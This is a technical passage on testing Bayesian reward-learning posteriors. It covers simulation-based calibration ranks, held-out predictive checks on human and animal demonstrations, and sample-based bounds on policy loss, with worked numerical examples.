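If a normal posterior has the right mean but half the correct spread, each end bin receives about 200 ranks and the middle bins about 25. A posterior that is 10% too narrow puts about 69 in each end bin, which is at the edge of the band, so an error of that size is only just visible by eye with 1,000 simulations. To find smaller faults, Talts and colleagues suggest plotting the cumulative distribution of the ranks. In their model of HIV prevalence in Kenya, every bin from 1,000 simulations stayed inside its band, but the cumulative curve showed a slight excess of low ranks. They advise against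 relying on a chi-squared test of the whole histogram, which performed poorly because it doesn't use the fact that real errors tend to produce one of a few shapes.

The test also fails when the computation is exact but the simulator and the learner use different priors. In one experiment, Talts and colleagues drew regression coefficients from a prior with standard deviation 10 and fitted a model that assumed 1, which produced a clearly U-shaped rank histogram. This mistake is easy to make in reward learning because rewards need a fixed scale. For example, the priors differ if the simulator draws raw feature weights but the learner assumes weight vectors of length one.

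### What the ranks add to coverage

The ranks give the coverage of posterior intervals without any further inference. With 99 samples, the interval from the fifth-smallest to the fifth-largest contains the true value when the rank is between 5 and 94. Those are 90 of the 100 possible ranks, so the interval has 90% coverage if the ranks are uniform. In the 20-bin histogram, the observed coverage of this interval is the share of ranks in the middle 18 bins, and the share in the middle ten bins is the observed coverage of the 50% interval. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2023) describes the test as a check on posterior intervals of many widths at once.

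The histogram also separates misses above the interval from misses below it. Suppose the lowest bin holds 75 ranks and the highest holds 25. Coverage is still exactly 90%, but if the test quantity is a policy's return, the true return falls below the fifth-smallest sample in 7.5% of simulations instead of 5%. A lower bound set at that sample therefore fails 50% more often than it should.

*Generative Modeling* (2025) tests a neural network that infers the parameters of an Ebola epidemic model. The test uses 2,000 held-out simulated epidemics, with 500 posterior draws for each. The ranks of one parameter passed a chi-squared test for uniformity (p = 0.59). The ranks of three others showed errors in the posterior's shape that were not visible in the coverage figures.

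### Which quantities of a reward to rank

A reward function has many dimensions, but only scalars can be ranked, so the tester has to choose scalar test quantities. This choice determines which faults the test can find.

The obvious quantities to test first are the weight of a feature and the reward of a state. Computing them requires no planning, and a non-uniform rank histogram shows which part of the reward was inferred incorrectly. However, every weight can pass the test even when the posterior correlations between weights are wrong.

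The return of a fixed policy depends on those correlations and takes little compute. The tester computes once how often the policy visits each state, discounting later visits, and the return under any sampled reward is then the sum of the state rewards weighted by those discounted visits. Applying the same increasing function to the true value and all the samples doesn't change their order, so the rescaling of returns that complicates the gridworld averages of Bajgar and colleagues would not affect ranks computed within each gridworld.

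Bajgar and colleagues' results give a reason to run this test. QVIRL, their variational method, had nearly perfect coverage on state rewards. They then used each method's posterior to choose a risk-averse policy that maximises the average return over the worst tenth of possible rewards. When evaluated on samples from ValueWalk, the slower Markov chain method, QVIRL's policy had an average return of 49.7 in the worst tenth, compared with 62.1 for ValueWalk's own policy. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL represents the tails of the posterior less well. Such an error could appear in the end bins of a histogram of return ranks.

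Policy loss is closer to what a user cares about, but ranking it takes more computation because the best achievable return has to be found separately for every sampled reward. With 99 samples and 1,000 simulations, that adds about 100,000 planning problems to the inference. Policy loss also produces ties, because it is zero under every reward for which the policy is optimal. Modrák and colleagues handle ties by picking a rank at random among the tied positions. If the policy is optimal under the true reward and under 40 of the 99 samples, the rank is drawn uniformly from 0 to 40. Without this step, a correct method would produce too many ranks of zero and appear to fail.

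The policy under test will often be one the learner computed from the demonstrations. This is valid because the proof holds for each set of demonstrations separately. However, the policy must not come from the same posterior samples that the tester then ranks. A policy tuned to those samples tends to score higher under them than under the true reward, so the samples and the true reward are no longer exchangeable. The tester can avoid this by ranking a second, independent batch of samples.

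### Why the likelihood catches errors that parameters miss

An algorithm that ignores the demonstrations and returns the prior has perfect average coverage and uniform parameter ranks, so neither check detects the problem. Modrák and colleagues show that this limitation applies only to test quantities that ignore the data, though many statisticians had attributed it to the whole approach. They recommend also ranking the likelihood $P(D\mid R)$.

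The true reward generated the demonstrations, so it usually gives them a higher likelihood than a random draw from the prior does. In the toy model, this happens about 70% of the time. If the algorithm returns the prior, the average rank of the true reward's likelihood among 99 samples is therefore about 69 instead of 49.5, and twenty simulations are usually enough to detect the difference. With exact inference, the samples come from the posterior, which is also conditioned on the demonstrations, so the average rank is 49.5.

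Modrák and colleagues tried several deliberate faults on a model with two unknown means, whose priors and measurement noise both had a correlation of 0.8:

| Fault | Ranks of the two parameters | Ranks of the likelihood of all the data |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the prior | Uniform | Fail after a handful of simulations |
| Ignores one of 3 data points | Uniform | Fail after about 20 simulations |
| Ignores one of 20 data points | Uniform | Only slightly off after 1,000 simulations |
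| Correct spread for each parameter, no correlation | Uniform | Fail sooner than any other quantity tried |

In the third case, the likelihood of the ignored data point alone revealed the fault fairly quickly. The equivalent mistake in reward learning would be an indexing error that drops the last action of every demonstration. If the demonstrations are long, the error would barely affect the total likelihood, so a tester who suspects such a bug should rank the likelihood of the last action separately.

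Modrák and colleagues also prove that, for any wrong posterior, some data-dependent quantity will reveal the error. The correct posterior density divided by the density that the algorithm implements always works. Computing this ratio requires the correct posterior, but the likelihood is a large part of it, which helps explain why the likelihood works well in practice.

If no demonstration could have reached a state, that state's reward has no effect on the likelihood. An algorithm could report almost no uncertainty about that reward, as AVRIL does in some states, without changing the likelihood ranks. The ranks of the reward itself would show a strong U-shape. A tester needs both kinds of rank because they reveal different faults. Adding the likelihood rank takes little extra computation, because a Markov chain already evaluates the likelihood at every sample, and the simulated demonstrator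 has already solved the planning problem for the true reward.

### Correlated chains and the cost of planning

The proof assumes independent posterior samples, but each state of a Markov chain resembles the one before. Correlated samples cluster together, so the true value lies above or below all of them too often, and the histogram develops spikes at its ends even when the chain is sampling from the right distribution. Talts and colleagues remedy this by thinning, that is, keeping only every $k$-th sample. The spacing comes from the effective sample size,

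$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+2\sum_{m\ge1}\rho_m}$$

where $N$ is the number of steps and $\rho_m$ is the correlation between states $m$ steps apart. When the tester ranks several quantities, the smallest effective sample size among them sets the spacing. If a U-shape survives the thinning, the chain is probably failing to explore the posterior. This could easily happen when two quite different rewards explain the same behaviour and the chain rarely crosses between them.

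Thinning adds a lot of computation to the test. A chain that changes one reward at a time by a small amount, as PolicyWalk does, moves slowly. If successive states of the chain have a correlation of 0.98 and the correlation decays geometrically, each effective sample takes 99 steps, and 99 of them take about 9,800. Chan and van der Schaar, who introduced AVRIL, point out in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that standard Bayesian methods have to run ordinary reinforcement learning at each step to evaluate the likelihood. A thousand simulations would then require solving about ten million planning problems. On one processor, this would take a little over a day at ten milliseconds per problem, which is plausible for a small gridworld, and 19 years at a minute per problem.

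Some methods avoid part of this computation. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced the ValueWalk sampler and reports that it scales better than PolicyWalk. Variational methods such as QVIRL produce independent samples, so they need no thinning, but they must fit a new distribution for every simulated set of demonstrations. The simulations can also run in parallel, and Talts and colleagues note that even a few are enough to catch gross errors.

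Sharing code between the simulator and the learner saves effort but weakens the test. Modrák and colleagues describe simulation-based calibration as a comparison between two implementations of the same model. If the simulated demonstrator and the learner both call a planning routine that uses the wrong discount factor, their errors match and every histogram is flat. A separately written planner for the demonstrator would expose the bug.

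### Testing near the observed demonstrations

The standard test averages over the whole prior, and a broad prior over rewards includes many that no person holds. An algorithm could pass on average but fail for the demonstrations a user actually has, or fail only for rewards that those demonstrations have already ruled out. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, propose a version that concentrates on the observed data. It treats the posterior given the real data as a new prior. For rewards, it would work like this:

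1. Run the inference on the real demonstrations $D_{\text{obs}}$ and draw a reward $R'$ from the resulting posterior.
2. Simulate new demonstrations $D$ from $R'$.
3. Run the inference again on $D_{\text{obs}}$ and $D$ together, and draw $L$ samples.
4. Compute the rank of $R'$ among these samples, and repeat from a new draw of $R'$.

The ranks are uniform if both inferences are exact, because

$$P(R'\mid D_{\text{obs}})\,P(D\mid R')=P(D\mid D_{\text{obs}})\,P(R'\mid D,D_{\text{obs}})$$

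so $R'$ is again one more draw from the posterior that the samples come from.

Säilynoja and colleagues show that the standard and posterior versions of the test can each report a problem that the other does not. They wrote a model of 50 groups, with five observations each, in two mathematically equivalent forms. Samplers had difficulty with each form, but only in a small part of the parameter space. The standard test found nothing wrong even with many simulations, while the posterior version detected the problem. In a model of predator and prey populations, the standard test reported faults that disappeared once the model was conditioned on observed data.

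The new version draws its "true" rewards with the same algorithm it is testing, which sounds circular. Säilynoja and colleagues answer that an error in either inference breaks the equation, and that an algorithm is very unlikely to be wrong in a way that stays consistent as data arrive. An algorithm that always returns the prior is an exception. The test draws $R'$ from the prior and compares it with more draws from the prior, so the parameter ranks are uniform. Using the likelihood as a test quantity, which Säilynoja and colleagues also favour, exposes the error here as well.

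In reward learning, if there are as many simulated demonstrations as real ones, the second inference uses twice the data. The posterior it tests is therefore narrower than the one the user will rely on, and may be easier or harder for a sampler to explore.

### Uses in reward inference and cognitive modelling

A search of work on inverse reinforcement learning, inverse optimal control and inverse planning found no published rank test of a reward posterior. The closest is the coverage test by Bajgar and colleagues. That test produced thousands of ValueWalk samples for each known reward, which is most of what a rank test needs. The ranks might explain why ValueWalk's coverage was slightly low. A U-shaped rank histogram would suggest that its chains hadn't explored widely enough, while a sloped one would suggest a bias.

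Work on human movement has mostly used parameter recovery, in which researchers simulate behaviour from known costs and check whether the estimates are close to them. *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics* (2021) infers the costs a person trades off when moving an arm or an eye, and reports accurate recovery on synthetic data. It also notes that the likelihood becomes computationally demanding with many parameters, because each evaluation requires solving for the optimal controller and the optimal filter that estimates the body's state.

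*Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) removes most of that computation. It models a person who sees a noisy stimulus, combines it with prior beliefs, and acts to minimise an expected cost. The method infers a posterior over the person's costs, beliefs and noise levels, which is close to a reward posterior. A neural network learns the optimal action for any combination of these parameters, so the sampler does not have to solve the decision problem itself. Training took 10 minutes, and drawing 20,000 posterior samples for a typical dataset of 60 trials took 10 seconds.

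They compared the posteriors with those from exact solutions, where these exist, and found that they matched closely. They also measured how far the posterior mean lay from the true parameters over many simulated datasets. A rank test would check whether the posterior has the right width, which that distance does not measure. At 10 seconds per dataset, 1,000 simulations would take less than three hours. The simulated people's optimal actions would have to come from another solver, because otherwise the test would not detect errors in the network.

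Cognitive models of decision-making have been tested on a much larger scale. *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* presents CogFormerV2, a neural network that returns posteriors for models in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. The parameters include how fast evidence builds up and how cautious the person is, but not what the person values. Inference is amortised, meaning that the network trains once, on 192 million simulated datasets, and then returns a posterior almost instantly, which makes thousands of test runs practical.

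CogFormerV2's expected calibration error over 1,000 randomly chosen model configurations was 0.021, a gap of about two percentage points between stated and observed coverage. The paper compares CogFormerV2 with networks that were each trained on a single configuration, for three model families. The last column gives posterior contraction, the share of the prior variance that the data removed.

| Model family | Calibration error, single-model network | Calibration error, CogFormerV2 | Contraction, CogFormerV2 |
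|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion decision | 0.017 | 0.023 | 0.968 |
| Racing diffusion | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.936 |
| Circular diffusion | 0.013 | 0.020 | 0.978 |

The high contraction matters as much as the low error because it shows that the network did not score well merely by returning something close to the prior. In the gridworld test of QVIRL, by contrast, most of the posterior was still close to the prior.

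### The test cannot show that the model fits people

Simulation-based calibration draws rewards from the assumed prior and generates behaviour from the assumed demonstrator model. If the learner assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 2, the simulated demonstrator also has β = 2, and the histogram can be flat even if real people have β = 4, plan only three steps ahead, or misunderstand the task. Running more simulations doesn't reveal these mismatches, because the test uses no human behaviour. The posterior version does use real demonstrations to choose which rewards to simulate, but it still generates the new behaviour from the assumed model.

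CogFormerV2 had good results on simulated data, but these did not guarantee accurate predictions of human behaviour. In three experiments with people, it broadly reproduced the participants' choices and response times, but in a truth-judgement task with 72 participants, its predicted response-time quantiles were off by 110 milliseconds on average. Some of the observed summaries fell outside the 95% predictive intervals. According to the paper, the fault may lie in the cognitive models rather than in the network's inference.

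A rank test could check the model itself if the tester had real data paired with known true parameters. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) runs this kind of test with 1,000 held-out pairs and 500 posterior samples per pair. On a simple Gaussian task, a network trained only on simulations had non-uniform ranks, while methods that also learned from calibration data had nearly uniform ranks. The paper attributes this near-uniformity to settings that pull the posterior towards the prior, so the improvement may be weak evidence of how much those methods learned. On data from a wind tunnel, no method's ranks were satisfactory. Reward learning has few pairs of real data and known parameters, because a person's true reward is known only when an experimenter has set the payoffs and the person cares about nothing else.

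## Predictive checks on held-out demonstrations

Researchers can test a reward posterior on real people without knowing what those people want. They withhold some of the recorded behaviour, predict it from the posterior, and compare the prediction with the record. However, this tests only predictions of behaviour, and a wrong reward can predict behaviour correctly.

### The posterior predictive distribution

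Write $\pi_R(a\mid s)$ for the probability that a demonstrator with reward $R$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, usually given by the Boltzmann formula. The posterior predictive distribution averages this probability over the reward posterior:

$$P(a\mid s,D)=\int \pi_R(a\mid s)\,P(R\mid D)\,dR\;\approx\;\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\pi_{R_l}(a\mid s)$$

For a whole trajectory $\tau$, the average comes last, because the person pursues one reward throughout:

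$$P(\tau\mid D)=\int \rho(s_0)\prod_{t}\pi_R(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\;P(R\mid D)\,dR$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of start states and $p$ gives the environment's dynamics. It makes a large difference whether we average over the posterior before or after multiplying the probabilities of each step. Suppose the posterior puts half its weight on a reward under which the person turns left 90% of the time, and half on one under which they turn right 90% of the time. Any single turn then has a 50% chance of being left. Averaging the probability of the whole sequence over the two rewards gives ten left turns in a row a probability of 17%, but multiplying ten separate predictions of 50% gives 0.1%.

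### The check, step by step

Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, set out the general method. For demonstrations, it works like this:

1. Set aside some complete trajectories, $D_{\text{new}}$, and run the inference on the rest.
2. Draw a reward $R_l$ from the posterior and compute the demonstrator's policy for it.
3. Simulate a replicate $D_l$ with as many trajectories as $D_{\text{new}}$, from the same start states and of the same lengths.
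4. Compute a chosen statistic $T$, such as the share of trips that use a certain road, for the replicate and for the real data.
5. Repeat for $L$ posterior samples and compute the share of replicates with the larger value:

$$p=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathbb{1}\bigl[T(D_l)>T(D_{\text{new}})\bigr]$$

A share close to 0 or 1 means that the person's behaviour looks unlike what the model produces. The share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 if the inference is exact, the model is right, and the true reward is drawn from the prior. The same argument shows that ranks are uniform in simulation-based calibration. Moran and colleagues prove a version of this result for a single fixed true parameter, which holds in large samples for statistics that are approximately normal.

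The proof assumes independent data points. Successive steps of one trajectory are not independent, so the tester should hold out whole trajectories instead of scattered steps. If the posterior is meant to describe a population, it is better to hold out all demonstrations from some people.

A failed check doesn't identify the fault, because a Markov chain that stopped too early and a wrong demonstrator model can both produce bad predictions. Running simulation-based calibration first helps, because if the algorithm passes, a failure on real behaviour probably comes from the model.

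### Checks on the training data

Many published checks compare the replicates with the same data that trained the model. This uses the data twice, since the posterior has already adapted to the behaviour it is supposed to predict. Moran and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a regression with 50 observations and 100 unknown coefficients. With a wide prior, the model overfits and estimates the coefficients poorly, yet it passes the check on the training data. It fails the check on held-out data. Recalibrating the training-data check so that correct models fail at the proper rate does not, by itself, make it better at detecting wrong models.

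A reward model with a separate parameter for every state has the same problem when it is fitted to only a few demonstrations. It can fit each odd turn in the training data by assigning a small reward to the right state.

Held-out data also lose their value with reuse. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) fitted rewards to nine mice in a task where the rewarded choice changes over time. It tried five settings for how much history the model uses and kept the one with the best test-set score. If all five settings were equally good and their errors independent, the best of the five scores would be about 1.2 standard errors too high on average. Scoring the chosen setting on a third set of data, unused until then, avoids this bias.

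### What each statistic can reveal

The most common statistic is the held-out log-likelihood, the average of $\log P(a\mid s,D)$ over the recorded actions. Like the log density in the coverage tests, it falls when predictions are too vague or too confident. Suppose a person takes the better of two actions 88% of the time. Predicting 88% scores −0.37 per action on average, predicting 99% scores −0.56, and guessing 50-50 scores −0.69.

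On its own, such a score only ranks models against each other, but comparing it with the replicates' scores checks whether a model's predictions fit the real choices. With 200 independent choices and a correct 88% prediction, about 95% of replicates would score between −0.27 and −0.46. A model that scores −0.60 on the real choices fails this check, even if every other model scores lower.

A calibration curve shows the direction of the error. The tester groups the predicted action probabilities into bins and plots how often the actions in each bin occurred. If actions predicted at 95% occur only 80% of the time, the model predicts more consistent behavior than people show. The posterior may be too narrow, or the assumed rationality coefficient β may be too high. A β that is too high shows up in the curve only if the scale of the reward is fixed separately, for example by setting the weight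 vector to length one. Otherwise the inference shrinks the reward to compensate, and the curve stays on the diagonal. A model that ignores the state and predicts each action at its overall frequency is also perfectly calibrated, so a curve on the diagonal does not show that the model has learned anything.

Both of these statistics take the person's actual position as given at every step. State-visit frequencies test whether simulated people end up in the right places without being reset to the recorded position. If a simulated person has a 2% chance of a wrong turn at each step, 64% of 50-step paths will contain at least one. Visit frequencies can also expose a missing feature. If people walk around a muddy patch that no feature records, the simulated paths regularly cross the mud, but the average log-likelihood barely changes because few recorded steps are next to the patch.

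Route choices can show that the model has pooled people with different rewards. Suppose half of a town's drivers always take the bridge and the other half always take the tunnel. A model with one shared reward can match the totals by giving each route a 50% probability. But it also predicts that each driver will switch routes between consecutive trips half the time, while the real drivers never switch. Routes that start badly and end well test the model's assumption about how far ahead people plan, since a person who looks only three steps ahead will not take a route whose benefits come later.

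### Random splits, new start states and new dynamics

If a tester splits the trajectories at random, the held-out ones mostly pass through the same states as the training ones. A lookup table of how often the person took each action in each state could pass the check, even though it contains no reward. The check is harder to pass if the tester holds out whole regions of start states, because the table has no entries there and the prediction has to come from the reward's features and from planning.

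*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that learning a reward lets agents generalise beyond the behaviour observed. Changing the dynamics tests that ability. For example, at a junction, the north road leads to a café and the south road to a park. One reward is 1 higher for reaching the café than the park, and another is 1 higher for taking the north road than the south road. With β = 2, both predict that people go north 88% of the time, so no amount of held-out behaviour from this map could distinguish them. If the north road closes and the south road is extended to fork to both places, the first reward predicts that 88% of people choose the café at the fork, and the second predicts 50%.

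### QVIRL's held-out scores

Bajgar and colleagues report held-out log-likelihoods for QVIRL on two Atari games, where it learned from raw pixels. They compare it with AVRIL, with IQ-Learn, which learns a single estimate of the Q-function, and with behaviour cloning, which copies actions without inferring a reward. Each method received 20 trajectories from a simulated expert that followed the Boltzmann formula.

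| Method | Pong: game score | Pong: held-out log-likelihood | Space Invaders: game score | Space Invaders: held-out log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QVIRL | 19.7 ± 0.6 | −2.09 ± 0.12 | 701 ± 42 | −5.19 ± 1.04 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 ± 9.7 | −8.79 ± 3.80 | 658 ± 34 | −18.62 ± 0.07 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 ± 0.2 | −12.43 ± 2.27 | 740 ± 31 | −8.99 ± 1.79 |
| Behaviour cloning | 19.1 ± 0.8 | −14.81 ± 0.49 | 597 ± 48 | −18.67 ± 0.05 |

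QVIRL's lead looks decisive, but Bajgar and colleagues scored the methods under different likelihoods. For the other three, they used action probabilities computed from a single set of estimates. For QVIRL, they used an approximate average over its uncertainty about the Q-values. Let $\mu_a$ be the mean Q-value of action $a$, and $v_{ab}$ the variance of the difference between the Q-values of $a$ and $b$. The predicted probability is

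$$P(a\mid s)\approx\left(\sum_{b}\exp\left(-\frac{\beta(\mu_a-\mu_b)}{\sqrt{1+3\beta^2v_{ab}/\pi^2}}\right)\right)^{-1}$$

The square root shrinks the gaps between actions, bringing their probabilities closer together. Take two actions whose mean values differ by 4, with β = 2 and a standard deviation of 3 on the difference. When the expert picks the action that looks worse, the single-estimate formula gives a score of −8.0 and the averaged formula gives −2.4. Two methods with the same mean Q-values could therefore get very different scores.

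A Bayesian method should average over uncertainty, so a better predictive distribution counts in QVIRL's favor. But the comparison doesn't show that its Q-values are more accurate. Scoring QVIRL's mean Q-values under the single-estimate formula would help separate the effect of averaging from any gain in Q-value accuracy.

If the published figures are averages per action, as their size suggests, every method did worse than uniform guessing on both games. Both games have six actions in their usual setup, so a uniform guess scores −1.79 per action. A uniform guess among all 18 actions of the Atari controller would score −2.89, still well above QVIRL's result on Space Invaders. The expert's true probabilities would score at least as well as a uniform guess on average, so QVIRL's predictions were wrong in some respect.

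Playing well evidently doesn't require good action probabilities. In Pong, IQ-Learn had the best game score but the second-worst log-likelihood, while AVRIL had the second-best log-likelihood but lost most of the points it played. Part of the explanation may be that several of Pong's actions move the paddle in the same way. A method that settles on one of two equivalent actions plays just as well, but its log-likelihood suffers whenever the expert chooses the other.

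On two smaller tasks, landing a spacecraft and driving on a highway, QVIRL's held-out log-likelihood was high after a single demonstration. The other methods overfitted at first and became competitive with more data. These results are averages over ten runs, again with a simulated expert.

### Correct predictions from a wrong reward

Suppose a demonstrator has β = 0.5 and the better of two actions is worth 4 more than the other. They choose it with probability

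$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.5\times4}}=0.88$$

An analyst who assumes β = 2 infers a gap of 1, because 2 × 1 gives the same product. The inferred reward is wrong by a factor of four, but it also predicts 88%. With enough data, the posterior becomes narrow around the wrong value, and the held-out log-likelihood, calibration curve, state visits and route choices all look right.

New dynamics don't reveal the error here, unlike in the café example. Q-values scale with the reward, so the error leaves $\beta Q^*_R$ and all the predictions unchanged in every environment. The check can detect the error only if the person's β changes. If they become more careful and their β rises to 2, they will choose the better action 99.97% of the time, while the model still predicts 88%.

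The error in scale is harmless if a planner only needs the best policy under the learned reward, since rescaling the reward doesn't change that policy. It matters when the learned reward is combined with a quantity measured in the true units. If the better action has a true benefit of 4 and a fuel penalty of 2, it is worth taking, for a net gain of 2. But the planner calculates a benefit of only 1, which is less than the penalty, so it rejects the action. Estimates of policy loss are also four times too small.

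Reusing the reward in another environment is riskier if β differs between tasks. Suppose a person chooses shops carefully, with β = 2, and driving routes carelessly, with β = 0.5. The better shop is worth 2 more to them than the alternative, and the better route 4 more. An analyst who assumes β = 2 for both tasks infers gaps of 2 and 1, and still predicts the probability of each choice exactly. In a new town, the person can have the better shop or the better route but not both. A planner using the inferred rewards picks the better shop, which leaves the person 2 worse off than the better route would.

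### Checks on recorded human behaviour

Straub and colleagues applied their method, which infers a person's costs and prior beliefs from movements, to recordings from three experiments. Participants threw bean bags at targets 3 to 11 feet away, slid a virtual puck by holding down a button, or pushed against a device with a set force between 10 and 160 newtons. They fitted seven cost functions to each participant's data.

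Straub and colleagues first drew the model's 94% predictive interval over the responses, which is a check on the training data. They then compared the cost functions by approximate leave-one-out cross-validation, which estimates how well the model predicts each trial from all the others. They show the results for one example participant per task:

| Task | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|
| Bean bag | Slight advantage for a cost that treats overshooting and undershooting differently |
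| Puck | Inconclusive |
| Force | Best fit for absolute error plus a cost for effort |

In the force task, changing the cost function greatly changed the prior beliefs the method inferred for the participant. Good predictions therefore don't establish what a person believes unless the cost function is also right.

The same ambiguity appears in their simulations. A person may throw short because overshooting is costly to them, or because they expect targets to be near. The posterior can't separate these explanations well because both fit the data. Like the road closure, a new condition helps where more data of the same kind would not. When the target is harder to see on some trials, prior beliefs influence those throws more while the costs stay the same. With 45 trials at each of two visibility levels, the method estimated both the costs and the prior beliefs well. With 90 trials at one level,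 the estimates were less certain and more strongly correlated.

### Checks on recorded animal behaviour

Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, tested whether mice in a maze pursue one reward or switch between several. The data came from ten thirsty mice that explored a 127-node maze in the dark for seven hours. The researchers cut the recordings into 238 trajectories of 500 steps and used five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the held-out set.

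With one reward, the held-out log-likelihood was −0.87 per step. With three, it rose to −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL, an earlier method. A uniform guess among the maze's four actions would score −1.39. Using three rewards instead of one raised the typical probability assigned to the mouse's actual move from 42% to 52%. This is fairly good evidence against a single fixed reward, with two reservations.

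The score kept rising as rewards were added, to −0.59 with four and −0.52 with six, so it doesn't show how many goals a mouse has. Sheng and colleagues chose three rewards partly because they could interpret them as seeking water, going home and exploring. The network that decides which reward is active at each step takes the mouse's current action as input, as well as its position. If the published score uses the network's output for the same step, the model already has information about the action it is supposed to predict, and extra rewards would raise the score even if mice never switched goals.

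The method returns a single estimate of each reward, not a posterior, so the mouse result tests the demonstrator model but not any stated uncertainty. A simulated gridworld in the same paper, where the true rewards are known, also suggests that better prediction may not mean more accurate rewards. The new method had the best held-out log-likelihood, but for one of the two goals, a simpler method with a single reward had a smaller value error (2.06 against 2.40). The paper's text reports that the new method had the lowest error for both goals. The difference is about the size of the new method's reported spread (0.37), so it could be due to chance.

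Bayesian studies of animals don't always include a held-out check. Schafer, Wikle and Hooten inferred what guppies value from 26 recordings of ten fish each in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Collective Animal Movement* (2020). They concluded that the fish care more about staying aligned with the group than about heading for shelter. They fitted the model to all 26 recordings and published animations of simulated fish for comparison by eye. A held-out check would be easy to add. Each recording ends when the first fish reaches the shelter, so one could fit the model to 20 groups, simulate the other six, and compare the simulated and recorded times to reach shelter.

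Other work compares the inferred reward with something besides behaviour. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) correlates inferred reward maps for maze mice with an ideal map based on the researchers' own view of what the mouse wants. For a mouse seeking water, the ideal map has a single peak at the water port. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) infers rewards from mice exploring an arena freely and finds a correlation of about 0.3 with measured dopamine, a brain chemical that carries reward-related signals. Dopamine is independent evidence, but this correlation accounts for only about 9% of the variance. Multiplying a reward by four leaves its correlations unchanged, so neither comparison could detect the scale error described above.

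## Bounds on policy loss from a reward posterior

Policy loss is how much less return a learned policy gets than the best policy for the person it serves. An engineer would like to know this before deploying the policy, and a reward posterior can give an upper bound, such as "with 95% probability, the policy loss is at most 0.9". Policy loss is better suited to such a bound than the reward of a single state, because demonstrations can determine differences in return even when they don't determine the reward.

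### From sampled rewards to a bound

The usual method comes from Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Let $V^*_R$ be the best achievable return under reward $R$, and $V^\pi_R$ the return of the policy being evaluated. The method works as follows:

1. Fix the scale of the reward. Brown and Niekum use a weighted sum of features and make the absolute weights add up to one.
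2. Draw $N$ rewards $R_1,\dots,R_N$ from the posterior.
3. For each one, compute the policy loss $L_i=V^*_{R_i}-V^\pi_{R_i}$.
4. Sort the losses from smallest to largest, $Y_1\le Y_2\le\dots\le Y_N$.
5. Report $Y_k$, where $k$ is a little larger than $\alpha N$.

The target is the α-quantile $q_\alpha$ of the posterior over losses, the loss that a share α of the posterior does not exceed. This is the value at risk in the upper tail, since larger losses are worse. With the $N$ sampled losses sorted in ascending order, the method uses one further up the list than position $\alpha N$, because the loss at that position is below $q_\alpha$ about half the time.

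To see how far, note that each independent sample falls below $q_\alpha$ with probability α. The number of samples below it is therefore binomial. $Y_j$ is at least $q_\alpha$ exactly when no more than $j-1$ samples fall below $q_\alpha$, so

$$P(Y_j\ge q_\alpha)=\sum_{i=0}^{j-1}\binom{N}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{N-i}$$

Brown and Niekum approximate the binomial with a normal distribution and look for the first index at which this probability reaches $1-\delta$:

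$$k=\left\lceil N\alpha+z_{1-\delta}\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)}-\tfrac12\right\rceil$$

Here $z_{1-\delta}$ is a standard normal quantile, 1.645 for δ = 0.05. With 1,000 samples and α = 0.95, the formula gives 950 + 1.645 × 6.89 − 0.5 = 960.8, which rounds up to 961. The bound is the 961st smallest loss, eleven places above the plain estimate. (The exact binomial sum gives this loss a confidence of about 94%, and the 962nd is the first to pass 95%. The formula is one place low because the sum it approximates includes one term too many, which hardly matters with 1,000 samples.)

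The bound also requires a minimum sample size. Even the largest of $N$ independent losses exceeds $q_\alpha$ only with probability $1-\alpha^N$, so 95% confidence takes at least 59 samples for α = 0.95 and 299 for α = 0.99.

### What α and δ each cover

The confidence level $1-\delta$ accounts only for sampling error. With $\delta = 0.05$, if the sampler were run many times on the same demonstrations, the reported bound would be at or above the posterior's $\alpha$-quantile in about 95% of the runs. This claim does not depend on the true reward, so it holds even if the posterior is badly wrong.

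Whether the person's actual loss lies below the quantile with probability α is a separate question, and the answer depends on the posterior being calibrated. Suppose the posterior over losses is roughly normal and centred correctly but half as wide as it should be. The true loss then lies below the 0.95-quantile in only 79% of trials. Drawing more samples makes the estimate of the quantile more precise, but the true loss still exceeds it 21% of the time. In a later method that uses preferences to bound returns, Brown and colleagues apply the confidence level directly to the demonstrator's true reward. This is the claim a user cares about, but sampling can't guarantee it.

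If the posterior is exact and the samples are independent, the uniform ranks of simulation-based calibration imply that the true loss is at or below $Y_k$ with probability at least $k/(N+1)$. For the worked example this is 961/1001, or 96.0%, averaged over rewards drawn from the prior. A tester who measures how often the bound holds should compare the result with this figure, rather than with the 90% obtained by multiplying the two 95% probabilities.

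### Correlated samples weaken even the first claim

The binomial formula assumes independent samples, which a Markov chain doesn't produce. As an extreme case, suppose the 1,000 sampled losses are really 50 independent ones, each repeated 20 times. The 961st smallest is then the 49th smallest of the 50, and it is at or above the 0.95-quantile with probability 72% instead of 95%. Choosing a higher-ranked loss can't restore the 95%, since even the largest of the 50 is at or above that quantile with probability only 92%.

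Correlation barely changes the average over many trials, which is still about 96% (49/51). It mainly makes individual runs less reliable, because the bound varies more around the quantile from one run to the next. If the chain gets stuck near one explanation of the behaviour, the average gets worse too.

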